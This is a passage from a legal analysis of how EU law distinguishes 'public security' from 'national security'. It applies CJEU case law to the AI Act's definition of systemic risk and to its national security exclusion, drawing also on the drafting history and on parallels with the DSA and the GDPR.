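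Public security and national security cover almost the same subjects. Public security expressly includes foreign relations and military interests, which many people would consider the core of national security. Subject matter therefore cannot distinguish the two terms, and neither can whether a threat comes from inside or outside the country.

EU legislation sometimes names public security and national security separately. An Advocate General's opinion at the CJEU (2025) quotes an example from the Return Directive, which governs the removal of people without a right to stay. Under the directive, an entry ban may exceed five years if the person is a serious threat to "public policy, public security or national security". The legislature evidently saw these as three different grounds, although they have the same effect in this rule.

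The remaining difference is in the nature of the threat, its seriousness and the particular circumstances. For example, the constant risk that criminals will disrupt the electricity supply is a public security concern. If there were evidence that a hostile state was preparing to shut down the national grid this winter, that would probably be a threat to national security. Both threats affect the same interest, but the second is more specific and could destabilise the country.

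This test does not cleanly separate national security from public security, because the free-movement cases also require a "genuine and sufficiently serious threat", not just a general fear, before a state can rely on public security. The difference is therefore one of degree, and the Court set each standard for a particular kind of measure. The free-movement cases concerned whether a state could restrict trade or expel someone, while *La Quadrature du Net* concerned whether it could keep records on everyone.

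Some national security work does not depend on a present threat. Paragraph 135 covers the prevention of activities "capable of" destabilising a country. The requirement of a present or foreseeable threat comes from paragraph 137, which concerns orders to keep everyone's data. An intelligence service that looks for terrorist plots before it has a suspect is still protecting national security, even if it could not yet justify such an order.

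### What the recent cases add

The cases of 2025 and 2026 concern how a state must justify a claim of national security more than how the term is defined. In *Elisa Eesti*, the case most relevant to technology, an Estonian telecommunications company applied in 2022 to use equipment from the Chinese manufacturer Huawei. The authorities considered the equipment a national security risk, and the company went to court.

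According to the CJEU's press release *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-354/24* (2026), Advocate General Ćapeta proposed that states may exclude equipment because its manufacturer poses a security risk. The authorities would have to assess the particular equipment and its intended use rather than rely on a "general suspicion", and the courts would have to be able to review whether the decision was proportionate. Ćapeta also observed that EU telecommunications law requires secure networks, so EU and national security interests converge.

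MediaLaws' *5G Infrastructure, National Security and EU Constitutionalism* explains that Ćapeta linked network security to both public and national security, and considered whether Article 52(1) TFEU could justify the restriction. Article 52(1) lists public policy, public security and public health, but not national security. A government that restricts the internal market for national security reasons may therefore have to justify the restriction on public security grounds, which makes the two terms harder to separate in practice. Ćapeta's opinion does not bind the Court, which had not yet ruled when Just Security's *Cybersecurity Meets Geopolitics at Top EU Court* discussed it.

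In another group of cases, Hungarian immigration authorities had to follow the security agencies' opinions without knowing the reasons for them. Matevžič (2026), in *Bukla (C-26/25)*, reports that the Court extended the duty from *ZZ* to asylum in 2022 and to certain residence permits in 2024. After the 2022 judgment, the agencies in several cases decided that the person was no longer a risk, so they did not have to disclose their grounds. Matevžič works for the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, which brought much of this litigation, so is not neutral, but the account suggests that at least some of the agencies' original claims were weak.

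In July 2026, the CJEU (2026) described a case in which Hungary had ordered a man to leave and banned him for ten years. Neither he nor the competent authorities had seen the information behind the decision. Matevžič regards *Bukla*, the latest judgment in this line of cases, as further support for the right to know.

The Court has also applied EU rules to terrorism, which it has cited as an example of a threat to national security. The European Database of Asylum Law reported that in April 2026 the Court ruled on a German law requiring indefinite entry bans for certain foreigners because of a terrorist threat. The case depended on the same Return Directive rule that lists both public security and national security.

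### Can a company draw the line before it sells a product?

Courts usually apply these tests to a measure a government has already taken, but a company that sells an AI system has to know beforehand which rules apply. Vogiatzoglou (2024), in *The AI Act National Security Exception*, argues that the distinction does not work at that stage.

Vogiatzoglou's argument starts from the overlap between the definitions. If national and public security protect the same interests, they differ mainly in timing. A threat to national security is severe and present or foreseeable, while a threat to public security is general and permanent. Nobody can say exactly when one becomes the other, least of all a company still developing a product. Intelligence services also work increasingly closely with the police, so knowing who the customer is may not be enough to tell which kind of security a system serves.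 Vogiatzoglou expects that companies supplying both kinds of user will need two versions of a system, one that complies with the AI Act and one that does not.

She is right that a company cannot predict which threats its software will be used against. Software that finds suspicious payments could help stop a planned terrorist attack one week and an ordinary fraud the next. But her account of the case law makes public security sound vaguer than it is, because the free-movement cases require a genuine threat. The Court used "general and permanent" to describe a risk that could not justify keeping everyone's data, not to define public security.

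The exclusion in the AI Act also depends on a system's purpose, which a company can often know in advance. If it builds a system for an intelligence service and sells it to nobody else, it does not need to know how imminent any attack is to tell whether the exclusion applies. A company with both police and intelligence customers could make one version that complies with the Act and sell it to both. Vogiatzoglou herself doubts that separate systems for national security would be profitable.

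Her objection is strongest when one agency does both jobs, or when police and intelligence officers share a system. The company may then be unable to tell the purposes apart reliably, and different national authorities could reach different answers. The Court's definition gives them a common starting point, but it does not settle how to classify a tool with mixed uses.

A company that must assess how strangers might misuse its model will rarely know of a particular attacker or plot before release. It can usually identify only a general risk that someone will use the model to cause serious harm. On the Court's reasoning, such a risk is closer to public security, even if an actual attack would threaten national security.

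## What does "public security" mean in the definition of systemic risk?

In the definition of systemic risk, "public security" probably covers the same subjects as in the Treaties, including a state's external security. The conditions a government must meet to rely on the term probably do not apply to the definition, because it serves a different purpose. The AI Act does not define the term, so both conclusions rest on the wording of Article 3(65), its drafting history, related provisions and the aim of the rules on models.

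### Three possible meanings

The narrowest possible meaning of public security is policing, that is, the prevention and investigation of crime. A provider would then have to consider how criminals might use its model. It would not have to treat a foreign army's use of the model, or a blackout that the model caused by accident, as a risk to public security.

The Court developed the Treaty meaning of "public security" in cases from *Campus Oil* to *Tsakouridis*. That meaning includes the functioning of the state's institutions and essential services, the survival of the population, foreign relations, military interests and some very serious crime.

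In everyday English, "public security" can also mean that people are safe from harm, whatever the cause. On this reading, a gas explosion would count as much as a bombing. The theft of a defence plan might not count, because it hurts nobody directly.

Commentators have tended not to discuss the choice. Groussot and Petursson count the AI Act among the recent digital laws that often refer to public policy and public security, but the cases they analyse concern other laws. Kutterer's *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an analysis of the December 2023 political deal, gives the list in full and later shortens part of it to "safety, security". Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, leaves out "public" even when quoting the definition. Both works are written as if "public" made no difference, though neither argues for an everyday meaning.

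### How the term entered the draft

The term "public security" seems to have entered the definition in the last days of the negotiations. On 24 November 2023, Spain, which then chaired the Council, sent the other governments a new draft of the exclusion. This draft, in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), protected the Member States' powers "concerning public security or national security". Spain took some of the wording from the Data Act, another EU law on digital markets.

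Four days later, the Council of the European Union circulated a second note under the same title. Its definition of systemic risk covered possible serious harm to products, capital, services and society, "including risks to national security, public policy and public health", but did not mention public security.

The *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), dated 6 December, has the five-item list now in the Article 3(65) definition, which includes public security and no longer mentions national security. The exclusion changed in the opposite direction, since its final text protects only powers over national security.

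The three items in the November definition closely resemble the grounds in Article 52 TFEU, which are public policy, public security and public health. The drafters apparently started from the Treaty's list and replaced public security with national security. When they brought back the Treaty term in December, they probably had its legal meaning in mind. However, they also departed from the Treaty's list by dropping public policy and adding safety and fundamental rights.

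Under the November wording of the exclusion, the Act would have required providers to look for risks to public security while leaving the member states' powers over public security untouched. A provider could then have argued that the most serious cases were the states' responsibility. Under the final text, it can make that argument only about national security.

The drafts give no reason for either change, and the negotiators may not have considered the two together. Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023), citing Euractiv, reported a provisional agreement on the rules for models after the first part of the final talks. The negotiators turned to national security on 8 December, according to Agence Europe. The Court can use drafting history to support an interpretation, but it would probably give little weight to an unexplained swap.

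### The wording and its translations

Courts usually assume that each item in a list adds something. This counts against the everyday meaning of "public security", because "safety" comes immediately before it in Article 3(65), and if both meant that people are safe from harm, "public security" would add nothing. The argument is not conclusive, since other items in the list overlap. A poisoned water supply, for example, harms public health, safety and society as a whole.

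The term "public security" also fits poorly with the policing meaning. The Act uses "law enforcement" and "criminal offences" in many places, so the legislature had clear terms for crime and chose a different one here.

EU laws have 24 official language versions, all equally authentic. In *Bouchereau* (1977), one of the cases from which the threat test comes, the Court held that it resolves differences between versions by looking at a provision's purpose and general scheme. Here the translations mostly support the same reading. German uses one word, *Sicherheit*, for both safety and security, as Spanish does with *seguridad*. In those languages, only the adjective "public" distinguishes "public security" from "safety" in the definition, so it must add meaning. French has two words, *sûreté* and *sécurité*, and the Treaty's free-movement articles use *sécurité publique* for public security.

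*Öffentliche Sicherheit* is the ordinary German term for public security in the Treaties, and the Court would give it an EU meaning, even though a German lawyer might also think of national police law, where it is a basic ground for police action.

### Public security elsewhere in the Act

The best support for the policing meaning is in the definitions of law enforcement in Article 3(45) and (46), which, in the European Commission's online text, include preventing threats to public security. But these definitions do not show that public security consists only of what the police do, since other activities may protect it too.

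The formula comes from a 2016 directive on how the police handle personal data. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted the same day, also uses it, but Article 23 lists public security as a separate ground for restricting people's data rights. Listing it separately would be pointless if public security meant only crime prevention.

Article 46(1) of the AI Act uses the term in much the same way as the Treaties. High-risk AI systems must normally pass a conformity assessment, a check that they meet the Act's requirements, before anyone can sell or use them. A national authority may waive this for "exceptional reasons of public security". The Council of the European Union recorded that, during the negotiations, the Parliament wanted a judge to authorise such waivers. The Council would not accept this, and Spain suggested that the Commission check them instead. The dispute was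 about how to control a state that invokes public security, which is also the concern behind the Treaty case law.

The same paragraph lists the protection of life and health, the environment, and key industrial and infrastructural assets as further grounds for a waiver. Since life and health are listed separately, public security must mean more than people's physical safety. The separate mention of infrastructure is harder to explain if public security has its Treaty meaning, which already includes essential services. The drafters may have had something closer to policing in mind, or they may just have preferred to be explicit.

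Article 78(3) restricts the disclosure of certain confidential information about AI used by police, border and asylum authorities if disclosure would jeopardise "public and national security interests". The phrase distinguishes public security from national security but gives little indication of what either covers.

*Recital 110*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, is more useful because it concerns systemic risk itself. It mentions negative effects on "democratic processes, public and economic security", and separately "serious consequences to public health and safety". Here again public security is separate from safety, and it is listed with interests of the state and the economy. The recital's examples include weapons development, interference with critical infrastructure and "unintended issues of control", meaning models that do not do what people intend. An accident of that kind may involve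 no criminal, so the policing meaning would fit only part of the legislature's concerns.

Under the Treaty cases, a state cannot use the public security derogation for purely economic aims, but the recital mentions public and economic security together. The limit on economic aims is meant to stop governments from disguising protectionism as security. A company that tests its model for dangerous capabilities is not protecting a national industry, so the limit has no obvious role here.

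### The Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 is the closest parallel, because it also requires companies to look for systemic risks to public security. Article 34(1)(c) requires very large online platforms and search engines, such as Facebook and Google Search, to assess actual or foreseeable negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security. Kutterer finds that the deal on AI models borrowed elements of the DSA. This is visible in the AI Act's reference to "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects".

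The DSA does not define public security either, but Article 36 gives some idea of what the term covers. It allows the Commission to require special measures from platforms in a crisis, defined as extraordinary circumstances that lead to a serious threat to public security or public health. The accompanying recital's examples include armed conflict, terrorism and natural disasters. War is a matter of external security, and an earthquake involves no crime, so the policing meaning is too narrow for the DSA. Article 34 also lists the spread of illegal content separately from public security.

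If the AI Act's drafters borrowed the term "public security" from the DSA, they borrowed a term that extends to war. This is still an argument by analogy, and the DSA is mostly about the content that platforms spread, while a model can also help its user carry out an attack.

### From an excuse for states to a duty for companies

In the Treaty cases, governments could use public security to justify restrictions, so a wide meaning gave Ireland more room to restrict oil imports. In Article 3(65) of the AI Act, public security is something that companies must help to protect, and a wide meaning gives them more to test.

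The main reason for reading the term strictly is that a derogation departs from a fundamental freedom. Groussot and Petursson add that a strict reading keeps control of the definition at EU level and so limits the powers of the Member States. Neither reason applies to Article 3(65), because it is not an exception to another rule and the Commission, an EU institution, enforces it.

It is less clear whether the test of a "genuine and sufficiently serious threat" to a fundamental interest of society applies here. Some parts of the test could apply even if others do not.

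The reference to fundamental interests can stay because it describes what public security protects. It excludes minor disorder, such as noisy neighbours or a brawl outside a bar.

The requirement that the threat be genuine cannot apply in its usual form, because a provider has to assess a model before release, when there may be no attacker and no plan. Groussot and Petursson note that the Court even required a "present" threat in a 2020 judgment on Hungarian higher education, a word it took from the rules on expelling EU citizens. The definition of systemic risk allows for earlier assessment by covering "reasonably foreseeable" effects. Article 3(2) also defines risk as a combination of the probability and the severity of harm, so an unlikely catastrophe can count. The word "reasonably" probably preserves part of the requirement, because a provider should not have to prepare for purely speculative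 dangers.

Seriousness still matters, but under the definition's other conditions, which concern market impact and spread at scale. The Court's more recent case law also suggests that seriousness was never part of the meaning of public security. In a 2023 case about using phone data to investigate an official's misconduct, the Court ranked preventing serious threats to public security above preventing "non-serious threats to public security". That phrase would be a contradiction if public security covered only serious threats.

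EU legislation supports this view, since the legislature adds a threshold when it wants one. The DSA requires a "serious threat" to public security before the Commission can act in a crisis, Article 46(1) of the AI Act requires "exceptional reasons", and the expulsion rules require "imperative grounds". The definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65) of the AI Act attaches no such qualifier to public security.

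It is still uncertain how severe a foreseeable effect must be for a risk to count as systemic. Kutterer describes a study, published by the Commission, of disinformation on platforms and the war in Ukraine. The study combined the danger of the content with the size of its audience, so more dangerous content needed fewer viewers to become a systemic risk. Kutterer warns that this method cannot simply be transferred to models, because the public cannot directly access their output as it can posts on a platform. But the basic idea seems sensible for models too. Workable instructions for spreading a disease could be a systemic risk even if only a few users obtained them, while mildly misleading advice would have to reach very many people.

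Proportionality, the last part of the Treaty test, applies to providers' duties rather than to the definition of systemic risk. Under Article 56, codes of practice should aim for measures that are proportionate to the risks and take account of their severity and probability. The *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* already contained the same words. A provider that finds a small risk to public security therefore does not have to take the measures that a large risk would require.

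A broad meaning also does less damage in the AI Act than in *P.I.* Critics of that judgment feared that a broad meaning would weaken long-term residents' protection against expulsion, whereas under the AI Act it means that a company has to run more tests.

A duty on a company that sells a product does not determine how a state defends itself, though a Member State might still object that the Treaty meaning of "public security" gives the Commission a say over military interests. That objection would be stronger if the Commission used the rules on models to direct a government's own security work.

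### Four threats compared

The table applies the three meanings to four ways someone might misuse a model. It covers only the term "public security", and a provider would also have to consider the rest of the definition.

| Threat | Policing meaning | Treaty meaning | Everyday meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass fraud by a criminal group | Yes | Only if it could directly threaten the population or disrupt essential services | Doubtful, because the victims lose money and are not physically harmed |
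| Help with a biological weapon | Yes, if the user is a criminal or terrorist | Yes | Yes |
| Attack on a power grid | Yes, if the attackers are criminals or terrorists | Yes | Yes, if people could be hurt |
| Theft of military secrets | Doubtful, because spying is a crime but mostly a matter for intelligence services | Yes | Probably not |

Mass fraud is the one case where the policing meaning is wider than the Treaty meaning. Fraud rarely reaches the threshold that *Tsakouridis* sets for crime, even when it has millions of victims. But a fraud that emptied enough accounts to start a bank run, or stopped pension payments, might reach it.

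Fraud could also fail another part of the definition, which requires a risk to be "specific to" the capabilities of the most advanced models. Kutterer points out that most of the risks OpenAI listed for GPT-4 had already appeared in smaller, earlier models, and asks whether such risks could still count. A provider could argue that scammers do not need an advanced model to write convincing emails, though this argument is weaker if an advanced model can run thousands of scams by itself.

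Under the policing meaning, the answer for the biological weapon and the power grid depends on who the attacker is. A provider usually cannot know this before release, and the model's help is equally dangerous to give to a terrorist or a foreign army. This is a good practical reason to reject the policing meaning. The Treaty meaning avoids the problem, since the threat in *Campus Oil* did not depend on an attacker.

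Military secrets fall most clearly within the Treaty meaning of "public security", which includes risks to military interests. A single theft of such secrets might still not be a systemic risk, because it may have little effect on the market and may not spread at scale. A model that can break into many well-defended networks is a stronger case for systemic risk.

### Does the choice of meaning matter?

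The choice makes little practical difference for most threats, because other items in the list cover them. A biological weapon endangers public health and safety. A long power cut also endangers safety, since hospitals and water pumps need electricity. Fraud on a very large scale may harm society as a whole.

A late change to the definition makes the list even less important. The *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* required a risk to have both a significant market impact due to its reach "and" negative effects on one of the five interests. The Act replaces "and" with "or", so, taken literally, a risk can qualify because of the models' reach alone, even if it harms none of those interests.

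The change also means that a model with few users can pose a systemic risk because of its possible effects. Its provider then does need to know what the list covers.

The choice of meaning therefore matters mainly for harm to a state's external position that does not directly hurt people, such as the theft of military secrets, the exposure of intelligence officers, or a forged message that causes a diplomatic crisis. "Safety" does not easily cover these. "Society as a whole" might, but if it covered every harm to a country, the other four items would be unnecessary. The phrase more naturally describes harm to the way a society works. Recital 110, for example, mentions damage to democratic processes and chain reactions that affect an entire city or community.

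Naming public security specifically also has a legal advantage. Suppose a provider refused to test whether its model could help steal defence plans. If the Commission relied only on "society as a whole", the provider could argue that such general words cannot bring defence matters into a law about the internal market. That argument is much weaker when the list includes public security, which the Court has held to cover external security since *Richardt* in 1991.

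A provider that follows the Code starts from the Code's own list of risks and may rarely need to interpret the five items. The meaning of "public security" matters if that list omits a danger or if a provider chooses another way to comply.

### Is the category too vague?

Carey argues that the whole concept of systemic risk is too indeterminate. In Carey's view, the Act turns the uncertainty about advanced models into a "flexible yet uncertain legal category" instead of resolving it. The capability test shifts as models improve, and Carey calls computing thresholds "empty" because companies cannot tell from them which risks the law is meant to prevent.

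The second part of the criticism is that much of the work of identifying systemic risks falls to the providers and to a code of practice that they helped to draft. Carey expects providers to favour risks that they can measure. The third draft of the Code, for instance, listed risks to fundamental rights only among the additional risks for "potential consideration". If Carey is right, some parts of public security will receive far more attention than others, because a company can test whether its model finds software flaws but has no comparable test for damage to foreign relations.

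Kutterer raised a similar concern about the definitions of systemic risk and high-impact capabilities, which are partly circular, and expected the circularity to encourage providers to contest their classification.

Still, there is a good case for leaving the category open. The Commission's 2021 proposal concentrated on particular uses of AI and had no suitable category for a general-purpose model such as the one behind ChatGPT. Carey accepts that detailed rules can prevent regulators from adapting, and does not suggest leaving these models unregulated. One of the article's examples, about EU rules on the mesh of fishing nets, shows the risk of being specific. The rules protected small fish, in line with the science of the time, but scientists later questioned catching the larger fish instead because it left a poorer breeding stock. A fixed list of AI dangers from 2023 could have gone out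 of date much faster.

Carey's criticism applies better to "society as a whole" than to public security. The list of interests does give providers some guidance on the harms they must look for. Public security is one of the better-defined interests on it, because the Court has been explaining the term since the 1980s. Reading the term in the Treaty sense would make the definition of systemic risk somewhat more certain without excluding new kinds of attack.

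Some uncertainty would remain, and the Court objected to similar vagueness in the French investment rule in the Scientology case. The AI Act is less open to that objection because the computing threshold and the Commission's decisions determine which providers have the extra duties. But a provider can also face a fine for a poor risk assessment, and a court would expect it to have had fair warning of what to assess. The Commission would have a strong case against a provider that had ignored biological weapons. A fine for overlooking a risk to diplomatic relations would be harder to defend, unless the Commission had first made clear that it reads public security in the Treaty sense.

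## What does the national security exclusion take out of the AI Act?

Article 2(3) excludes an AI system from the Act when anyone, including a private contractor, sells or uses it only for military, defence or national security purposes. The Act still covers systems used for police work and ordinary border control, as well as products sold for both excluded and non-excluded purposes. It is harder to decide whether the Act applies when a system moves from one purpose to another. Critics argue that the exclusion goes further than the Court's case law allows.

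### Reading Article 2(3) closely

The first sentence protects the Member States' competences over national security "in any event", whether or not the subject falls within EU law. Those words matter because the Court held, in the cases on asylum seekers and phone data, that a subject can concern national security and still fall within EU law.

A competence is a power to act, such as the power to run an intelligence service. The first sentence therefore does not exempt every product related to national security. If it did, the second and third sentences would be unnecessary.

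The second sentence deals with products and applies to three events: placing a system on the market, putting it into service, and using it. A company places a system on the market when it first supplies it in the EU. It puts a system into service when it supplies it for first use or starts using a system of its own. Use continues for as long as anyone runs the system. Each event can have its own purpose, so the seller of a system may have duties under the Act even when one of its users has none.

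The words "where and in so far" limit the exclusion to a system's supply or use for an excluded purpose. Software for reading satellite images can be outside the Act when an army uses it but covered when a farm insurer does. "Exclusively" means that supply or use that also has another purpose is not excluded. "With or without modification" means that the exclusion can apply whether an army adapts a civilian product or uses it unchanged.

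"Regardless of the type of entity" appears in all three sentences, with slightly different wording. The first sentence refers to entities "entrusted by the Member States" with national security tasks, so it covers a private company only if a state has given it such a task. The second and third refer to any entity "carrying out those activities", with no mention of a state's request. On a literal reading, a power company that used AI on its own initiative to detect foreign saboteurs could claim a national security purpose. The Court would probably resist that claim, because Article 4(2) TEU makes national security the responsibility of states, and a company that guards its own network is mainly protecting its business.

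The third sentence of Article 2(3) is needed because the Act also covers providers and users in other countries if the output of their system is used in the EU (Article 2(1)(c), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope*). Without an exception, an American company that analysed satellite images in the US and sent the results to a European army might have to comply. The third sentence exempts the company, but only if the output is used exclusively for excluded purposes. Foreign police forces have a separate exemption in Article 2(4). Unlike Article 2(3), it applies only under a cooperation agreement and only if the foreign country provides adequate safeguards for fundamental rights.

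### When a system changes or mixes purposes

Recital 24 deals with three situations that the article leaves open.

In the first case, someone uses a military or national security system for another purpose, such as law enforcement or public security. The system then falls under the Act, even if the change is temporary. The entity that uses it for the new purpose must make sure the system complies, unless it already does.

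In the second case, a provider sells a system for both excluded and non-excluded purposes. The system falls under the Act, and the provider must ensure that it complies. An intelligence agency can still buy the system and use it for national security, and that use remains outside the Act.

In the third case, the reverse of the first, a company sells a system for civilian or police purposes and an army then uses it for military ones. The recital says that the system should not fall within the Act. This must refer to the army's use, since the company's duties began when it put the product on the civilian market.

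The recital also lists "humanitarian purposes" among those that bring a system back under the Act. An army that used its targeting software to find earthquake survivors would therefore seem to have to comply, even if the soldiers and software were the same as before. Peacekeeping is less clear, because it is a military activity that often includes humanitarian work.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) adopt the recital's approach. They concern the practices that Article 5 of the Act bans, such as social scoring and most live facial recognition by police, but begin with the Act's general scope. The Commission considers that the exclusion depends on a system's purpose or use, not on who operates it. A company must comply with the Act if it offers both police and national security agencies remote biometric identification,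 which recognises people at a distance by features such as their faces. If an intelligence agency asks a private operator to run such a system to gather intelligence, that use is excluded.

In its guidelines, the European Commission also states that the Act always applies to AI used to prevent crime or threats to public security, and that it applies to the activities of Europol and Frontex, the EU's police and border agencies. This is the clearest official statement that the exclusion does not cover public security work, although the guidelines are not binding.

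### From an army to a city

Suppose a company develops software that recognises faces in live camera footage and sells it only to its country's army, to guard military bases. The army later lends the software to the border police for two months, to look for people smugglers. The company then sells the same software to a city, whose police want to catch pickpockets in the main square.

| Step | Purpose | Does the Act apply? | Who must comply? |
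|---|---|---|---|
| The company sells the software to the army | Military | No | Nobody |
| The border police borrow it | Border control and law enforcement | Yes, for as long as they use it | The border police |
| The company sells it to the city | Law enforcement | Yes | The company as provider, and the city's police as user |
| The army goes on using its copy | Military | No | Nobody |

The loan is the most awkward step because the recital makes the border police responsible for software that they did not build and may know little about. Under Article 25, anyone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties, including technical documentation that probably only the manufacturer can write. The Digital Omnibus delayed most of these duties until December 2027, but the bans in Article 5 already apply.

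At the third step, the city's plan would be illegal. Article 5 allows police to use live facial recognition in public places only for a few aims, such as finding a kidnapped child, preventing a terrorist attack or locating a suspect in certain serious crimes. These aims do not cover pickpocketing. The company could therefore have lawfully sold the army a tool that the city's police may not use against pickpockets.

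The loan becomes harder to classify if the intelligence service asks the border police, during those two months, to watch for one suspected terrorist. The Commission's example of the private operator suggests that this task would be excluded. The Act would apply again once the officers went back to looking for smugglers. The words "in so far" seem to require separating the tasks in this way, but that works only if somebody records who asked for each search and why. If the police ran both searches at once on the same footage, they could hardly claim to be using the system exclusively for national security.

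### How national security entered the text

The history of the exclusion's wording begins before the AI Act. On 6 October 2020, the Court decided *La Quadrature du Net* and *Privacy International*, which both applied EU privacy law to companies that handled data for intelligence services. On 10 February 2021, the Council of the European Union adopted its position on a new ePrivacy Regulation, which was meant to replace Directive 2002/58. *Data retention, location data, cookie banners*, by the digital rights network EDRi, quotes a clause in that position that excluded national security and defence activities "regardless of who is carrying out those activities". The exclusion expressly covered private operators acting on request.

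EDRi presents the clause as the governments' reaction to the two judgments, and the timing supports this. Agence Europe's *EU Council gives green light to draft regulation* reports that the final adjustments concerned data retention for public security and the exclusion of national security, and that Germany and Austria abstained. The regulation never became law, but Vogiatzoglou describes the AI Act's exclusion as an almost verbatim copy of the clause. The AI Act goes further in one respect, because the second sentence of its exclusion does not require a private company to be acting at anyone's request.

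The exclusion in the Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act was much narrower. It covered only systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes", and a recital limited this to uses within the EU's common foreign and security policy. Later that year Slovenia, which then chaired the Council, added national security to the exclusion. *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)*, a paper by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) that seven other organisations endorsed, sets the two versions side by side.

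The Council's negotiating position of December 2022 excluded military, defence and national security activities, whatever type of entity carried them out, and dropped the word "exclusively" from the Commission's proposal. The Parliament's position of June 2023 kept the Commission's version, which excluded only military systems. The two institutions therefore began their talks disagreeing about intelligence services and their suppliers.

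The final deal kept the Council's reference to national security and its phrase about the type of entity, but restored the word "exclusively". This probably explains a mismatch between the article and its recital. Recital 24 opens by referring to systems used "for military, defence or national security purposes", without "exclusively", which is close to the Council's 2022 text. A government might rely on that sentence to argue that a mixed use is exempt. The argument should fail because a recital cannot widen an exception beyond the words of the article, and the same recital later says that products with mixed purposes fall within the Act.

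The best evidence of lobbying comes from Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann (2025), in *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation*. For the journalism group Investigate Europe, they analysed more than 100 documents from closed meetings of the Member States' ambassadors. According to the minutes for 18 November 2022, France's representative said that the exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained at all costs". Eight other governments, including those of Italy, Sweden and Hungary, supported the French position at a later meeting. A source in the Parliament called the dispute one of the toughest battles of the negotiations and said the Parliament had lost.

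The minutes are good evidence of what governments wanted, and they show a large group of nine countries on one side. They are weaker evidence that France created the exclusion, because the word "maintained" implies that it was already in the draft, and Slovenia had added national security to the draft a year earlier. France seems to have defended a position that many governments already shared.

### Does the exclusion contradict *La Quadrature du Net*?

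The main legal objection is that the Act exempts private companies, which the Court had refused to do in *La Quadrature du Net*. Directive 2002/58 also excludes state security from its scope, and several governments had argued in that case that the Directive therefore did not apply to national laws ordering phone and internet companies to keep data for the intelligence services.

The Court rejected the argument in paragraphs 99 to 104. It began with the rule that a national security aim does not make EU law inapplicable. The directive regulates how communications companies handle data, so it also applies when a company handles data on the state's orders. If the state intercepts communications itself, without placing any duty on a company, the directive does not apply and the interception falls under national law, including the constitution and the European Convention on Human Rights.

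*Privacy International* (C-623/17) concerned a British law under which a minister could order companies to send communications data in bulk to the security and intelligence agencies. The agencies wanted the data purely for national security. The Court still applied the directive because the companies themselves had to send the data, and it held that EU law did not allow such a general and indiscriminate order.

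Vogiatzoglou concludes that the national security exception covers only "purely governmental practices", in which no private actor takes part. Article 2(3) of the AI Act does not include that limit. In her view, the article arguably conflicts with the case law, which she treats as EU primary law and therefore as ranking above the Act. A lawyer for the centre-right group in the Parliament told Maggiore and colleagues that the article went against fundamental rights, European law and "every Constitution".

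The reply is that the Court was deciding the scope of a different law, Directive 2002/58, and relied on the wording of that directive, which regulates companies. The EU legislature did not have to regulate AI at all, so it could choose to regulate only some of it.

*Privacy International* supports this reply. The governments had relied on a 2006 judgment about airlines that sent passenger data to the United States, in which the Court had found the transfer outside the older Data Protection Directive. Without saying that the earlier judgment was wrong, the Court explained that the older directive had excluded state security in general terms, regardless of who handled the data, whereas Directive 2002/58 required a distinction based on who did so. The answer therefore depended on how each law was drafted, and Article 2(3) of the AI Act expressly makes the type of entity irrelevant.

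Constantino and van der Linden (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Not Covered by the AI Regulation*, use *La Quadrature du Net* more modestly, to argue that the Treaties did not require the AI Act to exempt national security. This seems right, at least for products that companies sell, but it shows only that the legislature had a choice. The Court could annul the exclusion only if it found a higher rule obliging the EU to regulate these systems, and neither judgment identified one.

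The reply is therefore convincing on the exclusion's validity. The objection is stronger on the rest of EU law, because the AI Act cannot remove duties that other laws impose. Article 2(7) leaves the GDPR and Directive 2002/58 unaffected. A phone company that runs AI on its customers' data for an intelligence service may be outside the AI Act and still have to comply with the directive.

One of the French laws in *La Quadrature du Net*, for example, let the authorities require companies to analyse all their users' connection data automatically for signs of terrorism. The Court allowed this only when the state faced the kind of threat that justifies keeping everyone's data, and again only with independent review. The criteria had to be reliable and non-discriminatory, and a person had to check each positive result before the authorities acted on it. Those conditions look a lot like the AI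 Act's rules on accuracy and human oversight, and they bind the states regardless of Article 2(3).

Vogiatzoglou accepts that data protection law is a safety net of this kind. The gap is largest for systems that use no personal data, or only data about people outside the EU. Human rights law applies even to these systems, because the European Convention on Human Rights does not exclude national security and every EU country is a party to it.

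### How strictly the Court reads a similar exclusion

The GDPR also excludes activities "outside the scope of Union law", and its recitals give national security as the example. Two judgments on that phrase are the best guide to how the Court might read the AI Act.

The first is the CJEU's *Latvijas Republikas Saeima*, from June 2021. Latvia's road safety authority disclosed a driver's penalty points to anyone who supplied the driver's national identification number. The Court held that the GDPR's national security exclusion must be interpreted strictly. It covers only what state authorities do to safeguard national security, or activities in the same category, and an activity does not qualify just because it is typical of a state. Road safety does not protect the essential functions of the state or the fundamental interests of society, so the GDPR applied.

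The second case was closer to intelligence work. Austria's parliament had set up a committee to investigate possible political influence over the agency responsible for protecting the constitution and fighting terrorism. A witness who worked undercover against street crime asked to remain anonymous, but the parliament published his full name on its website. The parliament's president and the Czech government argued that scrutiny of a national security agency is itself a national security activity.

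The CJEU disagreed in *Österreichische Datenschutzbehörde v WK* (2024). It held that the exclusion depends on the type of activity, not on who carries it out, so even an agency whose main job is national security must follow the GDPR in its other activities. The inquiry was political scrutiny and did not appear to protect national security as such, though the Austrian court had to verify this. The Court added that the GDPR lets a state restrict people's data rights by law when national security requires it, but Austria had apparently not relied on any such law to justify publishing the name.

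Under the AI Act, as under the GDPR, the national security exclusion depends on the activity. An intelligence agency that used AI to rank applicants for jobs in its canteen would probably have to comply with the Act, because catering is not a national security activity. By the same reasoning, a ministry should not be able to exempt a system simply by having the security service run it. The European Commission evidently thinks that the GDPR cases apply to the AI Act, since it cites the Latvian judgment in its guidelines for the point that road safety is not national security. It also says in the guidelines that the administration of justice is not national security.

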